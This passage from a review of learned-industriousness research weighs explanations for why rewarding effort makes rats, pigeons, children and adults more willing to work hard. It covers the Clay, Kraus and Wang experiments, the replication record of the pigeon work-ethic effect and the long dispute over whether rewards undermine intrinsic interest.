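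Tedious work that everyone can do is a better test of whether confidence in one's ability explains the results. The children in the 1985 choice experiment already knew they could copy nonsense words, yet hard training still made them choose copying more often. Eisenberger points out that people who are sure they can do a job may turn it down because it is too unpleasant.

A defender of Bandura could reply that the children had doubted their stamina, not their skill. Children who can copy one page may doubt they can copy ten, and three days of demanding tasks may have shown them how much tedium they could bear. Researchers could test this by asking children, before and after training, how long they could keep copying if they had to and how unpleasant they would find it. If only the first answer changed, confidence would be the better explanation. Eisenberger does not report either measure.

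### What control over rewards does by itself

Learned helplessness is the finding that after animals receive shocks they cannot stop, they do worse at tasks where their actions would help. Overmier and Wielkiewicz pointed out in 1983 that the shocks in the original experiments were also unpredictable. According to Eisenberger, later evidence suggests that unpredictable shocks make it harder to learn which events go together, while uncontrollable shocks reduce motivation.

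Control over rewards seems to help animals learn new tasks later, even when it takes little work. Some early studies found that animals with this experience learned a new response no faster than untrained animals, but the response may have been too easy for any advantage to show. Volpicelli and colleagues tested this explanation with rats in 1983. Earlier experience of control helped the rats on a task they learned slowly but made no difference on one they learned quickly.

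A rat that earns its food may therefore become more active than a rat that gets it free, even if the work is easy. For this reason, the digging experiment by Lambert and colleagues could not separate the effect of effort from that of control. Eisenberger's experiment with shocks during lever pressing is better evidence that effort has an effect of its own, because both groups had earned their food and the rats that had worked harder for it slowed down less.

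Helplessness should have made the rats with free food choose the stiff lever less often than before, but the choice experiment showed no such decrease.

### Rewards that seem better after hard work

Hard work might also make the reward more attractive while leaving effort as unpleasant as before. In the earlier example, a rat values each option at the number of pellets minus k times the effort. Suppose k stays at 0.6, but hard work raises the value of each pellet from 1 to 1.5. The hard option, with two pellets for 3 units of effort, is now worth 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. The easy option, with one pellet for 1 unit, is worth 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The rat switches to the hard option, as it did when k fell to 0.4, and it still takes the easy option if both give one pellet.

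In Eisenberger's choice experiments, the rats worked for pellets in both phases and the children worked for money in both, so the results can't show whether they came to mind effort less or to want the reward more. A stronger desire for food would explain the shock version of the experiment better than Eisenberger's theory does, because enduring shocks for a bigger meal is not obviously effort. A stronger desire for the reward is a weaker explanation of why students wrote longer essays, unless the experimenter's approval was the reward in both tasks.

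Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance is one possible explanation for why rewards might gain value in this way. It holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and often change their beliefs to relieve it. In a 1959 study by Aronson and Mills, people who had gone through a difficult initiation found the group they joined more attractive than people who had joined easily did. In 1962, Lawrence and Festinger extended the idea to animals, arguing that an animal that works hard for its food relieves the discomfort by finding extra attractions in the food, the activity or the surroundings.

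Mirsky tested this with rats in 1975. The rats preferred a level alley to a sloping one, which showed that they disliked the slope. Mirsky then had them run in both alleys for food, and finally let them choose repeatedly between the two boxes where they had eaten. If effort had added to the appeal of the food or the place, the rats should have preferred the box from the sloping alley, but they showed no preference.

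Eisenberger also argued that dissonance arises only when people feel they have chosen to do something unpleasant. The learning-disabled children in his experiment had no choice about taking part, and still worked harder afterwards. This argument is weaker than it was in 1992. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some of them against their own views. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who had a choice about writing in favour of higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitudes than students who had none. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers and colleagues consider whether the instructions failed to create a real sense of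 choice. If choice doesn't matter, Eisenberger cannot use its absence to rule out dissonance, though an experiment on essays does not show that hard work produces dissonance.

### Within-trial contrast

Thomas Zentall, in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* (2013), proposed a simpler mechanism, which he calls within-trial contrast. An animal judges a reward, or a signal for it, by how much the animal's state improves when it appears. Suppose a pigeon's state starts at 0, one peck lowers it to −1, and 20 pecks lower it to −5. If the signal for food then raises it to 10, the improvement is 11 after one peck and 15 after 20. The bird should prefer the signal that followed 20 pecks, although both signals lead to the same food.

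Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, reported that eight pigeons preferred a colour that had followed more pecking. On some trials, one peck at a white circle produced two colours, such as red and yellow, and the bird got food if it pecked red. On other trials, 20 pecks produced green and blue, and the bird got food if it pecked green. When the birds later had to choose between red and green, 69% of their choices were for the colour that had followed 20 pecks. The number of pecks required just before the choice made no significant difference. In a preliminary experiment, where the colours appeared one at a time during training, pigeons showed no preference.

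Zentall describes similar results in starlings and people. Starlings tended to prefer a colour they had reached by flying the length of the cage 16 times over one that had taken four flights. In one experiment, adults clicked a mouse either once or 20 times to see pairs of shapes. They later preferred the shapes that had followed 20 clicks, 65% of the time, though most did not know which shapes those were. In another experiment, people preferred shapes that had followed a hard press on a sensor over those that had followed a light press.

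The contrast effect doesn't require effort. Pigeons also preferred colours that had followed a six-second delay, if a signal had warned them of the delay. They also preferred colours they had learned to peck when hungrier. If contrast explained learned industriousness, training with long waits should make food more valuable and animals more willing to work for it. Eisenberger found no such change in his delay experiments. The comparison is not exact, however, because pigeons showed no preference when the delay came without warning, and nothing in Eisenberger's description suggests that a signal warned the rats of long waits for free food.

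The pigeon result has a poor replication record. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and a colleague failed to reproduce it in 2007, and Zentall and Singer replied that the birds had needed more training. In *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons* (2009), Vasconcelos and Urcuioli gave their birds at least 60 extra sessions after the birds had learned the colours. The birds showed no significant preference for the colours that followed more work in either of two experiments, one using the original procedure and the other a procedure similar to the one used with starlings.

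In the same year, *Within-trial contrast* (2009) reported a reliable effect in pigeons that got food for every correct choice. Zentall's 2013 review still attributes failures to find the effect partly to insufficient training, but does not discuss the experiments with at least 60 extra sessions. It also notes that an earlier unsuccessful study by Vasconcelos and Urcuioli used only four birds, which chose the colour that had taken more effort to obtain about 62% of the time. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a later review of pigeon cognition, still lists the justification of effort among pigeons' biases. The effect in pigeons is at best modest and easily lost, which makes it a weak basis for explaining learned industriousness.

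Zentall also suggests that contrast between two tasks could explain learned industriousness. An easier task may seem lighter after a hard one, and a hard task may seem worse after an easy one. This would explain the choice experiments even though the rats already knew both levers. But if easy work made the stiff lever seem worse, rats that had made one trip per pellet should have become less willing to press it, and they did not. The effect of contrast should also fade with time, so it does not easily explain the difference that Wong and Amsel found after a two-month break.

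### Liking the reward and liking the work

Inzlicht and colleagues use the phrase "effort paradox" for the finding that people and animals usually avoid effort but sometimes value things more because of it. They distinguish between effort that adds value to its product and effort that is valuable in itself. A walker may enjoy a sandwich more at the top of a hill than at home and still dislike the climb. Inzlicht and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence concerns the product. For example, people pay more for furniture they have assembled themselves and are less willing to part with money they have earned than with a windfall.

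Effort might add value to what it produces, or it might be rewarding in itself. In the first case, a result worth V becomes worth V + w × effort × V, where w is how strongly effort affects the person's valuation. If w is 0.1 and the person puts in 3 units of effort, a prize of £10 feels like £13, and a loss of £10 feels like a loss of £13. If nothing is at stake, V is zero and effort adds nothing. In the second case, effort brings a benefit while the person is working, whether or not the work succeeds, and that benefit has to be weighed against the drawbacks of the effort.

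Under Zentall's theory, the reward gains value because the work is unpleasant. In a 2007 experiment by Singer, Berry and Zentall, pigeons had to either peck a key or refrain from pecking it for about 20 seconds before they saw the colours. The birds differed in which requirement they preferred, but they tended to choose the colour that followed the one they liked less. The more a bird preferred one requirement, the less it preferred the colour that followed that requirement.

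If reward makes effort less unpleasant, as Eisenberger claimed, contrast should weaken as training goes on. Zentall suggested something similar to explain one failed replication. The pigeons in that study already had long experience of working for infrequent food, and he thought this might have made 20 pecks less unpleasant to them.

An animal that prefers a signal it worked harder to get may also still avoid hard work when given the choice. When the pigeons chose between red and green, both colours required the same work. Anselme, Dreher and Güntürkün (2018), in *Pigeons Consistently Prefer Easy Over Harder Access to Food*, gave pigeons a bowl of uncovered grain and another in which sawdust covered the grain. The birds preferred the uncovered grain, and a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors did not reverse the preference.

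### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful change to Eisenberger's design would be to use different rewards in training and in the test. Rats would first learn that climbing a barrier leads to a large reward and taking a flat path leads to a small one, half of them with food as the reward and half with water. All the rats would then press a lever for food. Some would have a stiff lever, and each of these would be paired with a rat that presses a light lever the same number of times per pellet.

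Afterwards, the rats return to the barrier and the flat path, where the rewards are the same as before. The experimenters make sure rats tested with water are thirsty and those tested with food are hungry. In a final test, the two routes lead to equal rewards. The explanations predict different choices by the rats that pressed the stiff lever, compared with their partners.

| What training changed | Larger food reward behind barrier | Larger water reward behind barrier | Equal rewards |
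|---|---|---|---|
| Effort became less unpleasant | Climb more | Climb more | Take flat path |
| Food became more valuable | Climb more | No difference | Take flat path |
| Rats got used to going unrewarded | No difference | No difference | Take flat path |
| Rats learned that rewards take hard work | No difference | No difference | Take flat path |
| Rats learned to choose the harder task | Climb more | Climb more | Climb more |
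| Barrier seemed easy after the stiff lever | Climb more at first | Climb more at first | Take flat path |

Repeating the test a month later would show whether the difference lasted longer than a temporary contrast between tasks would. The experimenters would also have to check that both groups climbed equally fast when there was no other route, in case pressing the stiff lever had made the rats stronger. Testing Amsel's broadest theory would require another group, which pressed the light lever and then waited for each pellet. If those rats also climbed more, for water as well as food, coping with obstacles in general would explain the result better than a change in how unpleasant the rats found effort.

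## Whether people seek effort when no reward is on offer

Eisenberger expected even well-trained animals to take the easier option when the rewards are equal. Since 2022, psychologists have tested the stronger claim that people who have been rewarded for effort will later choose harder tasks even when no reward is offered.

The claim goes against the usual view of mental effort. Kukkonen et al. (2025) describe incentives as close to a prerequisite for it. Yet many people do a crossword every morning, and Inzlicht and colleagues mention that people sometimes choose mountain climbing and ultramarathons precisely because they are hard. But a climber may also love the view or the company, and hobbies do not show whether past rewards created the taste for effort. To test that, experimenters have to reward some people for effort and then remove the rewards.

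### Paid memory work, then unpaid sums

In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Georgia Clay, Christopher Mlynski and colleagues tested whether people seek effort when no reward is on offer. Their first experiment recruited 121 students at a German university. For about 15 minutes, the students did a memory task called the n-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the student presses a key if the current letter matches the letter shown one, two or three places earlier. Each student did five blocks at each of these three levels, in random order. After each block, a sum of money appeared on the screen, usually between 1 and 60 cents, but the experimenters did not explain what determined it.

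For half the students, pay depended on the difficulty of the block and on how hard their hearts were working. When people try harder, the heart contracts more forcefully, which shortens the gap between the electrical signal to contract and the moment blood leaves the heart. The experimenters paid more the further this gap fell below its resting length. Accuracy did not affect pay as long as a student got at least half the answers right, which almost everyone did. The other students received random amounts from the same ranges.

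Everyone then did 50 addition problems, each with four numbers that appeared one after another. At Level 1 the numbers ran from 1 to 3, and at Level 5 from 7 to 35. The students chose the level themselves and could change it along the way. They knew that they would earn nothing for the sums and get no feedback, and the experimenter had told them that nobody could see their screen. (In fact the experimenter could.)

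Students paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, and those paid at random chose 2.87. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. After adjustment for the students' ratings of their own mathematical ability, the p-value was .029, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the training had no effect. Without the adjustment it was .055, just above the conventional cut-off of .05. The students gave these ratings after doing the sums, which is not ideal for such an adjustment, although the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably.

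At any given difficulty level, the students paid for effort solved about the same share of the problems as the other group, and their hearts worked about as hard. So they did not just pick hard levels and then make little effort.

Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They could not measure heart activity online, so they based the effort group's pay only on the difficulty of the block. In the table, d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, adjusted for self-rated mathematical ability.

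| Online sample | People | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | .083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | .75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | .026 |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | .10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | .001 |
| All five | 1,457 | 0.22 | < .0001 |

Only two of the five samples reached significance on their own, which is roughly what a small, real effect would produce. If the true d is 0.22, a sample of 240 people will reach significance about four times in ten, and one of 500 about seven times in ten. The pooled estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.33, and the results varied between samples no more than expected by chance. Clay and colleagues registered their plans in advance for the last four samples. They also report every study they ran with this online method, so the average does not leave out failures.

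### Seeking effort or minding it less

Clay and colleagues conclude that people can learn to value effort. They also suggest that people may avoid effort because of their learning histories rather than a universal law, but the results can be explained without this stronger claim.

The students paid at random did not follow Hull's law either. They chose nearly Level 3 on average, though the law predicts that they would all choose Level 1, since harder sums gained them nothing. Perhaps they found adding 1, 2 and 3 over and over dull, or wanted to find out how well they could do. Whatever the reason, they already found harder sums attractive, and a person who does can move to a higher level just by minding effort a little less.

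Suppose harder levels relieve boredom by the amounts in the table below, and each level takes as many units of effort as its number. As in the earlier example with pellets, k is how unpleasant each unit of effort is.

| Level | Relief from boredom | Value if k = 0.9 | Value if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | **−0.8** | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.9 | **0.0** |
| 4 | 2.3 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
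| 5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

When k falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the best choice moves from Level 2 to Level 3, but effort is still unpleasant because k stays above zero. The online and laboratory results therefore fit the milder and bolder versions of Eisenberger's theory equally well. To support the bolder version, an experiment would need a hard option with no attraction except its difficulty, such as copying nonsense words when the alternative is sitting still and is just as boring.

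### Effort or difficulty

Clay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that people learned something about hard tasks without learning anything about effort. Money had followed demanding blocks so regularly that people may have developed a short-lived bias towards anything demanding, even though they knew that the money had stopped. Clay and colleagues think a few minutes of training was probably too brief to form such a habit.

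The pay scheme makes this explanation hard to dismiss. In the laboratory experiment, one-back blocks paid 1 to 5 cents, two-back blocks 10 to 15, and three-back blocks 40 to 60. A student whose heart barely responded during a three-back block still earned 40 cents, while the strongest response during a one-back block earned only 5. Difficulty therefore determined most of the pay in the laboratory and all of it online. The instructions also called the memory tasks 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, and the arithmetic came in Levels 1 to 5, so some people may have learned little more than a preference for higher numbers.

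One laboratory result suggests that people rewarded for effort come to seek it. Among students paid for effort, those whose hearts responded more strongly than others' to memory blocks of the same difficulty later tended to choose harder sums (r = 0.26). Among students paid at random, the correlation was zero. But the difference between the correlations was not significant (p = .19), and the students paid for effort had also earned more money if their hearts responded more strongly.

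The control group was paid at random and may have concluded that trying was pointless, so part of the gap between the groups could come from discouragement. Without an untrained group, the study could not show which way either group had moved.

Lin, Westbrook, Fan and Inzlicht (2024) used a more demanding comparison. They rewarded one group for choosing challenges and the other for performing well, so both groups had some control over what they earned. After the rewards ended, the evidence that rewarding effort made people choose harder work was limited for near transfer and mixed for far transfer. Later papers differ in how favorably they describe these results. Wang, Radovanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Practice what you preach*, report only that adults rewarded for effort kept choosing harder levels after the rewards ended. *The pleasure of effort*, by Jakub Kraus and colleagues, calls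 the results similar to Clay's but weaker.

One would expect a weaker effect if random pay had exaggerated the gap in Clay's experiments. But a weaker effect is somewhat surprising if Clay and colleagues are right to suspect that pay for success teaches people to avoid hard tasks, since that would widen the gap between the groups.

### Whether hard work became pleasant

Clay and colleagues point out that their choice test cannot distinguish between people who had come to enjoy effort and people who only felt drawn to it because it had led to money. A person can want something without enjoying it, as a smoker may want a cigarette that gives little pleasure. Kraus and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, tried to measure enjoyment more directly.

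The analysis included 194 people, who first did 20 blocks of the memory task, now with four levels. In each block, people in the effort group earned one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds by which their heart's contraction interval shortened, whatever the level, so a shortening of 7.6 milliseconds earned 38 cents. Each person in the control group received the same amounts as someone in the effort group, shuffled across the blocks. This design was better than Clay's because it rewarded the bodily response itself and gave both groups the same money.

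All participants then did 40 unpaid sums, half easy and half hard, with no choice of difficulty. Electrodes on the face recorded the activity of a muscle involved in smiling and one involved in frowning before, during and after the work. They also rated how much they wanted to do each set of problems and how much they had liked solving each one.

The smiling muscle was more active in the effort group than in the control group, but only in the seconds after people answered. After hard problems, its activity, measured relative to its level just before the problem, was about 12 percentage points higher in the effort group. After easy problems, the gap was about 5 points and not significant. The frowning muscle showed no difference between the groups at any stage.

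People in the effort group also did not rate themselves as wanting to do the problems more or liking them more, and a further statistical analysis strongly favoured the conclusion that the groups felt the same. If effort had become pleasurable, people either did not notice it or did not report it.

Kraus and colleagues found some support for the pleasure explanation when they compared activity in the smiling muscle with the ratings. In the effort group, people whose smiling muscles were more active overall tended to like the hard problems more. The researchers take this as evidence against mere relief, since people relieved to finish something unpleasant should not say that they liked it. But the same analysis found no reliable sign that a person preferred the particular problems after which the muscle was more active, so the association could reflect differences in how expressive or cheerful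 people are.

Relief still doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups, since their heart responses showed about equal effort on the sums and both groups solved about as many. The timing also fits conditioning. In training, people received money just after they finished working, and the smiling muscle later responded at that same point. On this reading, people had come to associate reward with having worked hard, and the work itself felt no better than before.

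Kraus and colleagues excluded 11 people from the effort group and 3 from the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .026). Five of the 11 had faulty contact between the skin and the heart electrodes, a problem that led to no exclusions in the control group. The experimenters needed live heart readings to work out the effort group's pay, so bad contact may have disrupted more of those sessions. That would be harmless, but uneven losses make it less certain that random assignment produced comparable groups, and the main result is not strong enough to dismiss this concern.

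### Stickers for trying

Wang and colleagues found a larger effect in 80 children aged four and five. An experimenter told every child that trying your best is the most important thing. The children then played four picture-search games and could ring a bell to stop at any time. Half earned a sticker for every 24 seconds they spent trying, and the other half earned one for every item they found. Children in both groups found about 17 items in all and collected about 18 stickers.

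The experimenter next gave each child a puzzle box that was glued shut, explained that this was a new game, and offered no stickers. The children who had earned stickers for trying worked at it longer before they rang the bell. Based on the statistic that Wang and colleagues report, the child rewarded for trying would have lasted longer in about two-thirds of all possible pairs of children from the two groups.

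The children rewarded for trying may have kept working at the box because they had learned that this adult likes children to keep going, which is a more obvious explanation than conditioning. They already persisted longer in the first search game, before many stickers could have changed how effort felt. They were responding to what the experimenter had told them about how to earn stickers, and could have carried the same lesson to the box. Wang and colleagues favour roughly this explanation, in which children try harder when adults' rewards match what those adults say about effort. The experimenter worked at a computer during the puzzle to make the children feel less watched, but was still in the room.

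The stickers also rewarded time on a task, which is what the puzzle measured. A child could do well at both by sitting with a toy and not ringing a bell, which need not be strenuous. The result is good evidence that rewarding persistence in one game can increase persistence in another, but weaker evidence that the children had come to like hard work. The experimenter didn't offer them a choice between an easy box and a hard one, so the result doesn't show which they would have chosen.

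### Exercise and postponed chores

Stähler and colleagues tested whether jump training, which went on for much longer than Clay's memory task, would make people like exertion more or choose to ride a bicycle harder. For both measures, the data favoured no effect over a training effect by a factor of about eight.

This result counts against learned industriousness only if the jumping was rewarding. Stähler and colleagues gave no rewards for effort, partly because they expected the training to bring its own, such as better fitness. The participants worked hard, reaching 92% of their maximum heart rate on average, but their general fitness did not improve, and nobody asked them whether they had noticed that they could jump higher. If they got little out of the jumping, Eisenberger's theory predicts no change, and the result supports the claim that effort has to lead to reward. If jumping higher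 felt like a reward, the theory's prediction failed, at least for exercise this intense.

Bernacer and colleagues got a positive result with light exercise, but this does not settle the matter because their study offered no outside reward either. Stähler and colleagues suggest that very intense exercise may be too unpleasant for its value to rise. They propose paying people in proportion to their effort, which would bring the method closer to Clay's.

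The jump study could also have missed a small benefit for two reasons. It had only 62 participants, so it was likely to detect only effects well above the 0.22 that Clay found online. Participants also rated how much they liked exertion while still pedalling, whereas Kraus found a difference only after the work was over.

*Breaking Procrastination Down*, by Anusha Garg and Jonathan Schooler, looks at everyday jobs instead of laboratory tasks. Its 238 participants worked on something they had been putting off, such as household chores or paperwork. Some split their job into parts and worked through them. Others did the same but saw a message such as "You did it! Nice going!" after each part, and a control group simply worked on theirs. After eight minutes, those who saw the messages were more eager to continue than those who had only split up the job (7.4 against 6.5, d = 0.43).

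They were no more likely to finish, but between 91% and 95% of each group reported completing the job within the 15 minutes, which left almost no room for improvement. The participants had also chosen among three studies with identical descriptions, so assignment to groups was less strictly random than in a proper experiment. Most importantly, they said how keen they were while still in the middle of the job, when those with parts left to do could expect more congratulations. The study measured motivation while praise continued, with no transfer task and no period without reward, so it bears on Clay's claim only indirectly.

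### Differences between people

An average gap of 0.22 could mean that nearly everyone became slightly more willing to work, or that a few people changed a lot and most didn't change. Research on how individuals value effort suggests the second explanation is plausible. In *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) had people choose between money and an item that came with various amounts of stair climbing. Some had experienced the effort and could see the item, while others only imagined both.

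People who had experienced the effort valued an item less when getting it would take more climbing, but more when they considered the climbing already done. Not everyone followed this pattern. More effort steadily raised an item's value for some people and steadily lowered it for others. For still others, a little effort raised the value and a lot lowered it, or the reverse.

Marcowski and colleagues capture all these patterns in one formula, in which effort brings a benefit and a cost at the same time:

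value = x × [1 + ω × δ₁ × E^γ₁ − (1 − ω) × δ₂ × E^γ₂]

Here x is the item's value without effort, and E is the amount of effort. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the benefit counts relative to the cost. The two δs set how strong the benefit and the cost are, and the two γs set how quickly each grows as effort increases.

If an item is worth £10 without effort, and ω is 0.5, δ₁ is 0.4, γ₁ is 0.5, δ₂ is 0.1 and γ₂ is 1, its value in pounds with E units of effort is 10 × (1 + 0.2√E − 0.05E). The item is worth £12 with 4 units of effort, £10 with 16 and £4 with 36, so a short climb raises its value for this person and a long one lowers it. Someone with ω close to 1 would value the item more with every extra flight of stairs.

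In these terms, effort training could raise ω, so that people attend more to the benefit, or lower δ₂, so that the cost has less effect. Training might then have little effect on someone who already sees effort mainly as a benefit, and a large effect on someone for whom benefit and cost nearly balance. Marcowski and colleagues did not train anyone, so this is a guess. Their formula also covers only the value of what effort produces, so it cannot represent a taste for unpaid work such as Clay's sums.

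Timing also matters for Clay's result, because people chose a level of arithmetic before doing it, when effort usually counts against an option. The smiles Kraus reported came after the effort, when people without special training also tend to value what they worked for. So even if people enjoy having worked hard, they may not choose to do it again.

### Size, duration and distance

The best estimate of the modern effect is Clay's pooled d of 0.22. This means that a random person from the group paid for effort would have chosen harder sums, on average, than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A change in how people value effort probably explains only part of this difference. Random pay may have discouraged some of the control group, difficulty alone may have attracted some of those paid for effort, and Lin and colleagues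 got weaker results with a stricter comparison. Wang's larger gap comes from a single study of 80 children and may have more to do with what they thought the adult wanted.

Clay and colleagues argue that an effect that is small after a quarter of an hour may not be small after years of schooling. This is reasonable, since Eisenberger's theory predicts that the effect grows with training. But the effect could also level off quickly, or disappear once people discover that effort is no longer rewarded. None of these experiments tested this by varying the length of effort training.

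Clay, Kraus and Wang also did not test anyone on a later day. In Clay's experiments, the unpaid sums came straight after the memory task and lasted about 20 minutes. The gap between the groups persisted throughout, and online the difficulty of the sums the control group chose fell more towards the end. The gap is therefore less likely to be a brief reaction to the last payment. But this test was still far shorter than Wong and Amsel's, in which rats returned to the lever after two months.

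The two tasks were also fairly similar. Clay's sums showed one number at a time, so people had to hold a running total in memory, much as they had held letters earlier. Both tasks came in short rounds on the same screen, in the same sitting, with numbered levels of difficulty, so the main changes were the content of the task and whether people were paid. Picture searches and a locked box differ more, although the same adult supervised both.

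A questionnaire came closest to testing for a general disposition. After the laboratory experiment, Clay's students rated statements about whether they enjoy challenges and using their abilities, and those paid for effort scored higher (3.18 against 2.90). That would have been a striking result for 15 minutes of training, but Clay and colleagues found no difference when they measured the same motive in their last two online samples, which totaled 733 people.

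## Rewarding effort, success or completion

Students in Clay's study earned money for effort, as long as they got at least half the answers right. Schools and employers more often reward results. A pupil gets marks for correct answers, however little effort they took, and a salesperson earns commission on sales but not on unsuccessful calls. People may work equally hard under both arrangements but learn different things about effort.

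Effort-contingent reward depends on how hard someone worked, success-contingent reward depends on the result, and completion-contingent reward requires only that the person finish. Suppose a teacher sets ten sums and gives one sticker for concentrating throughout, one for getting eight answers right, and one for writing something on every line. A pupil who guesses every answer and gets them all wrong still earns the sticker for completion.

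In most of Eisenberger's rat experiments, effort, success and completion went together. A rat that needed nine presses for a pellet always got it after the ninth, so it never finished the work without a reward. These experiments show what happens when hard work is reliably rewarded. People's hard work succeeds less reliably. Forer's pupils, for example, got many of the hard sums wrong.

### When effort becomes a sign of failure

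Clay and colleagues argue that paying for success can teach people to avoid effort. In an invented example, someone succeeds at an easy task 90% of the time and at a hard task 40% of the time, and each success pays 10. The table compares the average pay for each task under this rule and the other two.

| Rule | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for success | 9 | 4 |
| 10 for finishing | 10 | 10 |
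| 2 for low effort, 10 for high effort | 2 | 10 |

Under the success rule, the hard task pays 5 less on average than the easy one. Its prize would have to rise to 22.5 to match the easy task's average, and higher still to make up for the extra work. If effort can gain appeal by coming before reward, it should also lose appeal by coming before failure. Clay and colleagues say that effort then becomes a "secondary punisher", something people avoid because of what has tended to follow it. Under the completion rule, the two tasks pay the same, so Hull's law predicts that people will choose the easy one.

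Clay and colleagues suggest that people so often avoid effort because most schools and workplaces reward success. They expect places that reward individual improvement, such as Montessori schools, to have the opposite effect.

Their evidence comes from the memory task in their laboratory experiment. At harder levels, students' hearts worked harder and the students made more mistakes. Difficulty accounted for about 37% of the variation in performance that the analysis had left to explain, but less than 1% of the variation in heart response. The feeling of effort would therefore have been a poor predictor of failure, and the level shown on the screen would have been a much better one. The result is stronger evidence that people fail more often at hard tasks than that effort itself comes to signal failure. Clay and colleagues did not pay anyone for success, so they did not test whether such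 pay makes people avoid effort.

Rewarding success can also encourage effort. Suppose the person succeeds at the hard task 40% of the time when trying and 10% when not, and each success earns a reward of 10. Trying then raises the average reward from 1 to 4. This gives people a reason to work harder at their current task, but also to choose an easier one next time. For example, rewarding exam results may teach pupils to revise more for mathematics if the subject is compulsory, but to drop it if they are allowed to.

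People may also take effort as a sign of failure even when it is helping them. In *Interest and effort in learning and performance*, Kehle and Urhahne (2025) note that learners often interpret effort as a sign that they are learning badly or lack ability, partly because they have little idea how well they are doing. In Kehle and Urhahne's two studies, with 152 and 120 participants, effort predicted better learning. Showing students the benefit of their work earlier might correct the mistake without changing what earns the reward.

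### Whether rewards undermine interest

Psychologists have long argued about a different kind of harm, in which people lose interest in an activity after being rewarded for it. In the early 1970s, Deci, and separately Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, found that people who had been rewarded for an enjoyable activity did less of it once the reward ended than people who had never been rewarded. Deci paid students a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Lepper and colleagues studied drawing in nursery-school children, and *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation* reports that they included only about half of the children, those who had shown the most interest in drawing beforehand.

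Most later experiments have followed the same plan. One group earns a reward for doing an interesting task, and another does the same task without a reward. Both groups then have a free period in which they can continue or do something else. The experimenters measure how long people continue, how interested they say they are in the task, or both.

Deci and Ryan proposed that a reward reduces people's interest by making them feel less in charge of what they do. People also learn from a reward for doing well that they are competent, which can offset the loss of interest. Lepper and colleagues proposed instead that people who receive a reward come to believe they did the activity for it.

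Eisenberger and Cameron (1996), in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, objected that the experiments' results had other possible explanations. Children who draw more because of a reward may be tired of drawing by the time the free period starts. People may also be briefly disappointed when the reward stops. Both effects should pass, so an experimenter who tests people immediately could mistake them for a loss of interest. If the reward came regardless of performance, people might have learned that they had no control over it, as in learned helplessness. Eisenberger and Cameron concluded that rewards do harm only under "highly restricted, easily avoidable conditions".

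Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that all three kinds of reward in the table did harm. In the table, d is again the gap between rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations, and the examples come from Eisenberger and Cameron, who use roughly the same three categories.

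| What earned the reward | Example | Effect on free-period activity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Reward for working on a puzzle, solved or not | −0.40 |
| Completing the task | A dollar for each puzzle solved | −0.36 |
| Performing well | A cinema pass for beating 80% of players at pinball | −0.28 |

Researchers in this dispute count solving a puzzle as completion, although it is also success. A d of −0.28 means that a random person from the rewarded group would do less in the free period than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. Rewards for taking part and for completion also reduced the interest people reported, but by less than half as much as they reduced activity. This difference would fit with tiredness or disappointment explaining part of the drop in activity, although questionnaires may just be a less sensitive measure. Positive feedback increased activity.

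The two sides also accused each other of poor analysis. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) argued that an earlier review by Cameron and Pierce, which had found no general harm, used inappropriate procedures and contained errors. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) wrote that Eisenberger and his co-authors had withdrawn or failed to defend many of their earlier claims.

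*Learned Industriousness and Intrinsic Motivation* (Gear, 2007) summarises another meta-analysis, by Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), which found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks. For interesting tasks, rewards increased motivation when they were given for meeting or beating a clear standard. They reduced it when they were only loosely tied to what people did or when they signified failure, as when someone received less than the full amount. Deci and colleagues' average for performance rewards may therefore combine people who learned that they had done well with people who learned that they had not. If so, rewarding success does most harm to those who keep missing the reward, which is close to Clay's worry about hard tasks.

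Gear tested whether learned industriousness could explain both the harm and the benefit. In the experiment, 162 undergraduates did easy or difficult find-the-difference picture puzzles, and some earned money for it. In the free period they could do more of these puzzles, try other puzzles or read magazines. Students who had earned money for difficult puzzles spent longer on that kind of puzzle than students who had done them unpaid. With easy puzzles, the money had the opposite effect.

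This pattern counts against the view that payment in itself destroys interest, and it fits Eisenberger's claim that reward for easy work makes people less willing to make an effort. But the main measure was time spent on the same kind of puzzle, so the experiment provides little evidence about far transfer. It also came from one side of the dispute, since Cameron and Pierce supervised the thesis and Eisenberger sat on the committee.

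Gear also describes a 2003 experiment by Pierce and colleagues, in which some people earned rewards for meeting a rising standard and others for meeting a constant one. The rising standard led to more interest afterwards. People's confidence did not differ in the same way, so Bandura's theory does not easily explain the result.

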